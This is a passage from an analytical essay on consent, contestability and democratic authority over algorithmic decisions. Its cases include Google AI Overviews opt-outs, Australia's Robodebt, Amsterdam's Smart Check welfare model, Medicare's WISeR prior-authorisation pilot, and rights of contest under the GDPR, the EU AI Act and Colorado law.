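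Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body set up with money from the Oversight Board's trust, reported a higher rate. In its first months, up to late summer 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, about a third of which were within its remit. It issued more than 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them. But many of these were default decisions, in which the user won because the platform had not supplied the post in question. Those cases show that platforms were slow to cooperate, not that they judged posts badly. And none of these rates measures how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly appeal when they think they will win.

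The rights also depend on usable forms, because an outsider who gives up before submitting a notice never gets the rights that follow from it. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram had made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content, and that their complaint systems did not let people explain themselves or attach evidence.

A notice can also come too late. In a Romanian case, someone placed an online advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law requires online marketplaces to check advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. The operator must confirm that the advertiser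 is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Under this ruling, the advertiser's acceptance of the website's terms cannot replace that consent.

### The publishers under the summary

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The summaries draw on other people's websites, which may lose visits from readers who are satisfied with the summary. Google has defended the feature by pointing to its popularity, and told investors in July 2025 that it had more than two billion monthly users. That figure is weak evidence of adoption, even by the standards of the mandate claim, because Google shows the summaries by default and the count includes people who scrolled past them.

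The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of searches without an AI summary and 8 per cent of searches with one. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of question that produces a summary, since simple factual queries might attract few clicks anyway. Still, publishers have good reason to worry, and for a long time they had no practical way to keep their work out of the summaries. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes the European Commission's concern that publishers could not opt out without also losing access to the search results they relied on for readers.

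Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, acted first, ordering Google on 3 June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Google must also attribute the content it uses with clear links, and it has until early March 2027 to finish the changes. After comments from a public consultation, the CMA added a right to refuse the use of content for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A second set of CMA rules, issued the same month, requires fair ranking, including in AI Overviews, and gives businesses a way to raise concerns.

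Google began testing the opt-out control with some British websites and said it would extend it worldwide. It also said opting out would not count against a site in ordinary search results, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*.

The European Commission has not reached a decision in its formal investigation, opened in December 2025, into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and, as DW reported, whether it puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers to say by 28 August whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to. The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* describes this as a possible step towards a formal inquiry, although one was already open. On 29 October five French publishing organisations added a complaint about the launch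 of Google's AI summaries in France that July. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the case could lead to binding changes or fines and that the groups' public statement contained no traffic figures.

Independent outlets in Turkey had earlier lost much of their traffic because of changes to Google's search algorithms. An interim order of 8 October now requires Google to let Turkish news publishers refuse AI uses without losing visibility elsewhere. The order goes further than Britain by also requiring Google to reflect the economic value of publishers' content. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the announcement gave no deadline or technical method.

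A right to opt out gives a publisher control over its own articles, which Facebook's voters never had over anything, but it may not protect the publisher's income. Cohen and Davies argue that the main harm comes from Google keeping readers on its own page, and that an opt-out does little about this. Suppose that ten newspapers cover a story and 1,000 people search for it. By Pew's percentages, the newspapers compete for about 80 clicks if Google shows a summary and about 150 if it doesn't. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write the summary from the other nine, so that newspaper competes for the same 80 clicks and loses its link in the summary. The newspapers would compete for 150 clicks again only if nearly all ten opted out together.

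This resembles the position of students who would have liked TikTok switched off for everyone but did not want to leave alone. The CMA hopes that the opt-out will also strengthen publishers when they negotiate payment. That could work for a large news organisation whose reporting nobody else can replace. A small site selling garden advice has little to threaten Google with, because it does not meet Taylor's condition that leaving must hurt the powerful party.

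The British regulator consulted publishers as parties affected by Google's summaries, whether or not they used the feature, and their comments helped shape an order that Google must obey. The summaries' popularity was relevant to how the regulator designed the remedy, since readers also have interests, but it did not settle whether publishers were entitled to a remedy.

### Fair procedures and the right to rule

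A company might respond with better procedures, such as publishing its rules, giving reasons, hearing appeals from users and outsiders, and submitting to independent judges. Abiri thinks that such court-like procedures can justify how a platform moderates content, but cannot explain why it should hold so much power over public speech. The Oversight Board is the leading example. It issues reasoned opinions and aims to build precedents, but it borrows these forms from courts whose authority comes from a political community. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues more generally that corporations can adopt fair procedures, but their authority still does not come from the consent of those they govern.

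Lazar distinguishes between how someone uses power and who has the right to hold it. A tenant-screening vendor could have an excellent appeals department and still owe the applicant an explanation of why it has the right to judge her.

The reply, which Abiri partly accepts, is that procedures make decisions less arbitrary because they force a company to find reasons for what it does and to treat similar cases alike. For the woman in the Instagram image, it mattered far more that somebody eventually looked at the report than whether Meta had a theoretical right to run a platform. The reply is even stronger for people who share Taylor's view of freedom. On that view, the wrong lies in living under someone's power to interfere at will, so a procedure that really restrains the company removes part of the wrong.

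*Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* also helps to explain the disagreement by separating complaints about what platforms do to society from the moral complaint that they dominate their users, which could be sound even if platforms changed nobody's behaviour. It treats a company's own rules and public regulation as potential substitutes, since either can serve the same policy goals. That seems right where the goal is fewer wrongful removals, but it is less convincing as an answer to domination, because a company can usually rewrite its own restraints. Facebook ended its votes against the wishes of nearly nine in ten voters, and Meta changed its hate speech rules without having to ask the Board.

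Meta cannot repeal the Digital Services Act. Abiri recommends binding public rules of this kind, along with ways for affected people to contest and shape them, because their authority comes from outside the company. The Act puts some of Meta's power under rules made by a legislature that Europeans elect, though it does not show that Meta deserves that power. That legislature does not represent the Indian woman in the Instagram image, who would need a law in her own country for the same protection.

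## What happens when a welfare agency is the one that adopts?

Unlike Meta, a welfare agency has an instruction from an elected legislature to decide who gets what. It is also the hardest adopter to avoid. A rejected tenant can try another landlord, but usually only one office pays unemployment benefit, and a claimant who dislikes its software can leave only by giving up the money. By Taylor's conditions, the option to leave gives her little power, because she may have no other income and the agency saves money if she leaves.

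A claimant doesn't consent to the agency's software by applying for a benefit. She applies because going without the benefit would be worse, much as Hume's man stays aboard the ship because he would drown if he left it. The number of other agencies using the same system doesn't matter to her, since none of them can pay her. If the agency has the authority to judge her by software, that authority must come from the statute that gives the agency its powers.

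### How far a mandate reaches

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from civil servant to minister, parliament and electorate. That chain is much closer to democratic authorisation than anything a screening vendor can offer. A claimant's vote counts as much as a taxpayer's, and voters can remove a government that treats claimants badly. The chain is weaker for migrants, who may receive benefits without being able to vote in national elections.

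A statute authorises particular decisions, made in particular ways. It may say who qualifies and how to count their income, and leave officials to work out which claims look suspicious. When an agency buys software for that job, the supplier may settle questions that nobody put to the legislature, such as how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate by mistake. Engin and colleagues think an agency can lose control before the system runs, if it cannot specify what it needs in the contract or check what the supplier tells it. Abiri, drawing on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, adds that agencies can end up making rules by updating a model, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule.

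The law does not expect a minister to read every claim. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the British principle against delegating decisions has become permissive since the 1940s, and asks whether it still suits an age of algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction between a tool and a new holder of power also applies to suppliers. A supplier needs no mandate of its own to carry out the calculation a statute prescribes, but it is making policy if it chooses the calculation itself.

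### Debts that came from an average

The Australian government itself chose the wrong calculation when it tried to recover overpaid benefits from 2015 to 2019, through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the system averaged a person's income over the financial year and compared the result with what she had reported while receiving benefits. It treated the difference as evidence that the government had paid her too much.

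In a simplified example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Three people each earn $26,000 in a year and report every dollar correctly. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle each of them to $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150.

| | Fortnights on benefit | Correct payment for the year | Entitlement by averaging | Invented debt |
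|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $1,000 every fortnight | 26 | $3,900 | $3,900 | $0 |
| Earns $2,000 every other fortnight | 26 | $7,800 | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| Earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims | 13 | $7,800 | $1,950 | $5,850 |

Averaging is accurate for the person with a steady wage. It goes wrong for the second person because it spreads her earnings over fortnights in which she earned nothing. The third person fares worst because the calculation counts wages from a job he had already lost. Irregular work and spells of unemployment are common reasons for claiming a benefit, so the method was least reliable for the people most likely to be assessed with it.

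The agency had a mandate to recover overpayments, but nobody in the table had been overpaid. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* explains that, to claim money back, officials had to be satisfied that a person had wrongly received it in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. The scheme also made recipients prove that they did not owe the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

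According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the government continued the scheme even though tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. Deanna Amato, one of the scheme's targets, brought a test case in 2019 that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that depended on averaging.

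The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It is a statement by a government whose opponents had run the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records about A$112 million in payments in 2022 and a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share of the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

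### Parents whom a model picked out

According to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm helped decide whom officials would investigate, but it did not calculate debts. In 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a sign of risk. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake.

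Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) describes the algorithm as one of the causes. It seems right not to treat it as the only one, since the harsh repayment demands would have ruined families however officials had found them.

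Anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the error in Robodebt. An error in a self-learning model is harder to reproduce, because an official may see a parent's high score without knowing what produced it. Cofone argues that an agency that uses AI must still defend the reasoning behind its decisions. A statute that allows investigations of suspicious claims presumably requires some ground for suspicion, and a high score is not one unless someone can explain what it reflects.

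The resignation also shows that a mandate adds accountability. Dutch ministers had to answer to a parliament, whereas Facebook's users could not remove its board after losing their votes. But the ministers resigned only after people had been falsely accused for years, and their resignation did not itself return anyone's money.

### Amsterdam asks its claimants

When Amsterdam's officials began designing their own system, Smart Check, in 2019, they wanted to avoid another scandal. It would screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements and make unannounced home visits. By the city's figures, more than half of the existing investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

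Amsterdam built the model in-house, using a method that lets people see how each factor affects the score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis based on the city's code and data, the model used 15 facts about an application, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out nationality, gender and age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

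In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised it on welfare. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the members' comments. But after two more meetings they still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They thought it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

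Its first bias test, in May 2022, went badly. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

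The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, improving one measure generally makes another worse. Officials chose to equalise the second measure so that every group would bear a similar burden of needless investigations. That was a reasonable way to share out harm, but a legislature might have wanted to make the choice itself.

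The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before automating. They made the opposite mistakes from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in its training, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had contained real problems and more to those whose files had not. In tests, the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

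The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city tried the model on live applications in the summer of 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that one reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

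Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did asking them change anything?

The consultation changed the model's design but not the decision to use it. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That is accurate for the variables, but the members mainly advised the city not to run the experiment at all. They had what Frey and Schneider call affective voice, and the city could consider their objection and still proceed.

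If the members' advice had been binding, the project would have ended about 20 months earlier, before any applicant faced a live investigation because of it. The discrimination they feared did appear in the pilot, but this does not prove them right about everything. Even an unbiased model would not have resolved their complaint that so much checking was out of proportion to so little fraud. It is also unclear whether claimants would have gained in the long run if the members had stopped the project, since the city would have kept relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were biased too.

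Elected politicians had little more say at the start. City council members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to launch, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told reporters that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. But Groot Wassink had to defend the results to them. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that some parties would have rightly criticised him. Having to answer to elected representatives seems to have had more effect than the claimants' letter, although the bias tests gave those representatives grounds to object.

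In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) says this was because an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city created a successor a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members and must explicitly weigh their advice if it arrives on time, but need not follow it. Members of the old council cannot join, which the city explains as a way of giving others a turn. That may be the only reason, but the rule also excludes the people with the most experience of opposing such a project.

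### Paid out of what Medicare saves

Amsterdam wrote its own software, but the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has brought in private companies to judge requests for treatment. CMS runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. On 1 January 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where patients now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. The companies may use AI to review the requests.

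The argument for such checks is serious. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that this can encourage them to order too many. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Some of that waste also harms patients, because unnecessary procedures carry risks.

The difficulty is how the companies are paid. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that they receive a percentage of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim. Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors the cost of their reviews. Suppose a company's share is 10 per cent and it wrongly refuses 100 procedures costing $2,000 each. If 20 patients overturn the refusal and the rest give up, the company earns $200 for each of the remaining 80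 procedures, or $16,000 in total, whereas it would have earned nothing by approving all 100.

CMS anticipated this. A clinician must review every refusal, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor scores for quality reduce its pay. But losing the payment only leaves the company where it would have been had it approved the request. As in Nozick's argument about deterrence, a company that is rarely caught has little financial reason to be careful, unless the quality scores reflect refusals that patients never challenge.

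The early results were poor. In letters from the first three months, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, despite a three-day limit. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters by late February, and CMS questioned patterns of refusals by Washington's contractor, Virtix Health. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had mostly fixed the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

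These letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread delays and refusals, with some reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 pages in October. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. The number of refusals does not show how many were mistaken, and Hanson cautions that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, however, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed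 in about two.

Terzo also describes a retired carpenter who had chosen traditional Medicare to escape this kind of review. That was his one effective choice of provider, and it stopped protecting him when traditional Medicare changed its method. He could switch to a private Medicare plan, but many of those plans already use AI to check requests.

WISeR is the clearest case of an agency extending its mandate to a vendor. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the notice launching the pilot was a rule affecting the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS had to submit it to Congress first. GAO also found that the notice effectively transferred authority over some claims to the companies. As Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) explains, Medicare's usual contractors still formally approve or reject a claim, but they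 must follow the companies' conclusions. GAO's decision concerned procedure and did not settle whether Medicare may use AI this way.

In June a House committee voted to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The Senate vote gives WISeR more democratic backing than satisfied contractors could, although declining to debate a repeal is not the same as approving the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

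### The case for automating

These failures do not show that people do the job better. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. Engin and colleagues credit the administrative law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, among others, with arguing that well-designed algorithms can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect and challenge. Two caseworkers may unknowingly treat the same application differently, while anyone with access to a program can test it by changing one fact and running it again.

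Even Robodebt offers some support for this view. Because every case contained the same mistake, the government could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. If thousands of officials had each misjudged a few claims differently, many victims would probably never have learned of the errors. But consistency also meant that one bad formula affected hundreds of thousands of people before anybody stopped it.

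Speed matters too, especially to someone waiting for money to buy food. Smuha's *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* lists speed among the main attractions for governments. Software could approve straightforward claims immediately, leaving officials more time for difficult ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Its mistakes would result in wasted letters, while Smart Check's could send an investigator to someone's home.

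Arguments that AI improves welfare decisions are easier to find than evidence that it does. Smart Check was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Before the pilot, the city told the public in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model was fairer and more effective than staff. It was neither when used on live applications. An agency relying on the internal tests would have adopted the model in good faith and made its service worse.

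### Decisions that a person has to answer for

In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), Zeynep Engin and David Hand argue that some decisions should stay with people even if software would make them better. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that no one can fully specify in advance. They argue that final authority over such decisions must rest with a person who takes part in making them and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. An algorithm can't fill this role even if it keeps a record of what it did, because nobody can remove it from office.

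On this view, Coglianese and Lehr are right about consistency and inspection, but their points concern the quality of decisions rather than who is responsible for them. Improving the system could even make the problem worse, because officials will be less willing to disagree with a system that performs better, and their supervision may become a formality. Using a second AI system to check the first does not add anyone who can take responsibility.

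One objection is that people already take responsibility when they write the rules. Engin and colleagues reply that this fails in cases the rule-writers did not foresee. The reply works when someone must judge whether a patient needs an operation or whether a parent's mistake was dishonest. It is less convincing where the statute leaves nothing to judge. If every family with two children gets the same payment, a minister can answer for the program that pays it without an official approving each payment.

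Human approval would not have made Robodebt lawful either. An official who approved the same averages under the same instructions would have raised the same unlawful debts, although one with time to check the payslips and permission to refuse might have noticed the problem. Smart Check had three stages of human review after a flag, and the city still investigated more people. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, observes that the human reviewer often comes at the end of a process whose aims and limits other people have already set. Reviewers also could not have seen Smart Check's bias in any single file, and the city found it only by comparing groups. Engin and colleagues accept this, and want institutions to monitor the overall pattern of decisions as well as have people make the most serious ones.

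A workable compromise might let software approve claims by itself but require a person to make any decision to refuse, reduce or reclaim a benefit. This would keep most of the gain in speed and have people handle the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. WISeR's requirement that a clinician review every refusal looks like a version of this compromise. But the clinician works for a company that patients cannot vote out and that earns more when Medicare pays less.

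## Can a right to contest make up for consent that was never given?

A Medicare patient did not choose the company that refused her injection, but she can appeal, and if she wins she can have the treatment. This right might partly make up for the consent she never gave. But someone who is asked for consent can refuse in advance, for any reason or none, while someone who contests a decision has to do so afterwards and persuade somebody else that their reason is good enough.

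### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

Contestability is about challenging a past decision, while recourse is about getting a different decision in future. Suppose a tool rejects a tenant because of an eviction on her record. If the eviction was hers, it would help her to know that she could get the next flat by finding a guarantor. But if it belongs to a stranger with the same name, following that advice would mean finding a guarantor to make up for the vendor's mistake.

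Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes a cooperative applicant who trusts the decision and follows the advice. Contesting is adversarial, because the applicant suspects a mistake and the landlord or vendor may prefer that she never finds it.

Researchers disagree about how much contestability should include. Alfrink and colleagues (2023) take a broad view, in which it protects people against illegitimate and unjust decision-making as well as errors by keeping open a way for humans to intervene. On that view, the tenant could challenge the vendor's role in letting flats as well as her own result. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to support a demand that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough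 to trigger a review. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, and hold that developers and decision-makers have to justify its use.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also define it narrowly, but look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Let *y* be 1 if the tenant would pay her rent and 0 if she would not. The landlord cannot observe *y*, so he accepts applicants whose probability of paying is above some cut-off *τ*. There are then three decisions to compare:

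- The *normatively correct* decision matches *y*. It accepts her if she would in fact pay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision accepts her if *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) > *τ*, where *x* is her true record.
- The actual decision accepts her if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the record the vendor holds.

The table applies this to three invented applicants, with a cut-off of 90 per cent.

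| | Tool's estimate | Estimate from accurate records | Estimate with rent references added | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor holds a stranger's eviction | 60% | 95% | 97% | Proof that the eviction is not hers |
| Little credit history, but always paid her rent | 80% | 80% | 95% | The references |
| Recent eviction of her own | 70% | 70% | 75% | Recourse, such as finding a guarantor |

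The second applicant has the hardest case to make, because the tool read her records correctly. She needs someone to consider facts the tool left out. Mary Louis was in this position when she offered SafeRent's client her rent references and learned that it did not accept appeals. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence as well as possible makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. A landlord might still ignore it, because reading references takes time.

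Evidence can also come from the model itself. A vendor could usually have trained many equally accurate models by making slightly different technical choices. Suppose it trains ten, and seven reject the tenant while three accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the models are wrong about her, so one picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. That is a good reason to review the decision, although the landlord could fairly reply that most of the models rejected her.

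### What the tenant would need

Abiri calls a working right to contest a "credible second look". For the rejected tenant, it would have to start with notice that a system judged her, and which one. A US federal memorandum that Abiri cites as a model required agencies to give people notice, human review and remedies when AI affected their rights. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memorandum's April 2025 replacement kept the right of appeal but dropped the notice. People can still appeal a result they dislike, but they may not know that software produced it or what kind of mistake to look for.

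The tenant also needs reasons. Software often gives these as *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have altered the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote explain that many of these can be true at once, and the ones useful for recourse are seldom useful for contesting the decision. Advice has to involve something she can change, like her income, while evidence of discrimination is about something she usually can't, like her race. A vendor that chooses which explanation to send can therefore pick one that doesn't help her contest the decision.

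Sending every relevant explanation soon becomes impractical. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were male, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test the forbidden characteristics in combination as well as separately. With *n* characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote propose instead letting people choose a limited number of changes to test. The applicant could then test what she suspects, and the limit would make it harder to copy the vendor's model.

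Even a good explanation may not reveal an error in her file. If it mentions only her income, she won't learn from it that the vendor has put a stranger's eviction in her file, so she needs to see the file itself. She then needs a reviewer who can overrule the result. Abiri adds that reviewers must be guaranteed access to the record, including information about the model when the decision depends on it, and that the company should not be able to choose which cases they hear. Deadlines should be short, and a company's silence should not count as a refusal.

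The remedy is a particular problem in housing. By the time the tenant wins, the landlord has probably let the flat to someone else. She can get her file corrected, and perhaps money or the next vacancy, but not the home she applied for. For the girls in Almendralejo, a review would come only after other people had copied the pictures. The EU is now trying to prevent harms of this kind. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a ban on certain AI systems that generate intimate images without consent applies from December 2026.

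If she wins, the institution should also change the rule that produced the mistake, or the next applicant will have to fight the same case. Under Robodebt, the government kept using income averaging even though tribunal members repeatedly rejected it. Abiri wants institutions to publish a register of appeals, with their outcomes and any rule changes that followed.

People who did not choose the system can drop out at any of these stages. A customer knows which company she deals with and has an account to complain through, while the tenant may know only that nobody called her back. If only half of the wrongly rejected applicants who reached each of the first four stages, from notice to a reviewer with power to reverse, got past it, one in sixteen would reach a remedy. Some non-users never enter the process. A pedestrian hit by a car on Autopilot has no decision to appeal and can only sue for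 damages.

### Three laws, and who can use them

Three laws come close to giving people a right to contest: Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, and a new Colorado statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | The person whose data the decision concerns | The person subject to the decision | The person whose access to housing, work, credit or another listed service is at stake |
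| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | Ones that automated technology materially influenced |
| What they can demand | A human's intervention, a chance to give their view, and a challenge | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Reasons, correction of wrong facts, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
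| Who enforces it | Regulators and courts | National authorities | The state attorney general alone |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | From August 2026, on the wording of the Act | From January 2027, unless a court delays it |

None of the three requires a person to be a customer of the company that made the system, which is a considerable advantage over platforms' voluntary schemes. They differ more in what they let a person do.

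The GDPR generally prohibits decisions that software makes alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The right to contest in Article 22 applies to the contract and consent exceptions. Where a law authorises the automation, that law has to provide its own safeguards, so a benefit claimant's protection depends on what her national legislature wrote.

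European law therefore treats the right to contest as an addition to consent. Someone who has consented to an automated decision may still challenge it, and an organisation that offers an appeal still needs one of the three grounds to automate the decision. The consent also has to come from the person concerned, so a landlord's subscription would not count as the tenant's consent. The landlord might rely on the contract exception, since the tenant wants a lease, but he would have to show that automation was necessary, and many landlords manage without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting this exception apply even where a person could have made the decision.

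The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a landlord who looks briefly at each result can say that he made the decision himself. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a European tenant might have a claim against a screening vendor she has no contract with. In a 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to more, including a chance to test the model on corrected facts. Companies would object to the cost and the loss of trade secrets.

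The AI Act's right is weaker because it requires only an explanation, not a reconsideration of the decision. Its start date is also unclear. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the right began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a company could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

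The AI Act's separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to assess them is also postponed until December 2027. Until then, someone may have a right to an explanation of a system that the Act does not require anyone to tell them about. The Act's list of high-risk systems also covers only some tenant-screening tools. It includes those that assess creditworthiness, as many do, but probably not those that only search for evictions and criminal records.

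Colorado's law, which replaced a broader state AI act in May 2026, fits the tenant's case best because it expressly covers home leases. A landlord who uses a covered tool must give notice beforehand, although a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, he must describe the tool's role in plain language and tell her how to find out its name, who developed it and where it got her data. Most renters in TechEquity's research could not have named the company that screened them, so this disclosure alone would be an improvement.

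She could then correct a record that wrongly attributes a stranger's eviction to her, but the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The reviewer must have authority to override the result, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the tool's output. This is close to the second look that Abiri describes. But the landlord has to offer this review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. A landlord with two flats and forty applicants might say that reconsidering any of them is not commercially reasonable.

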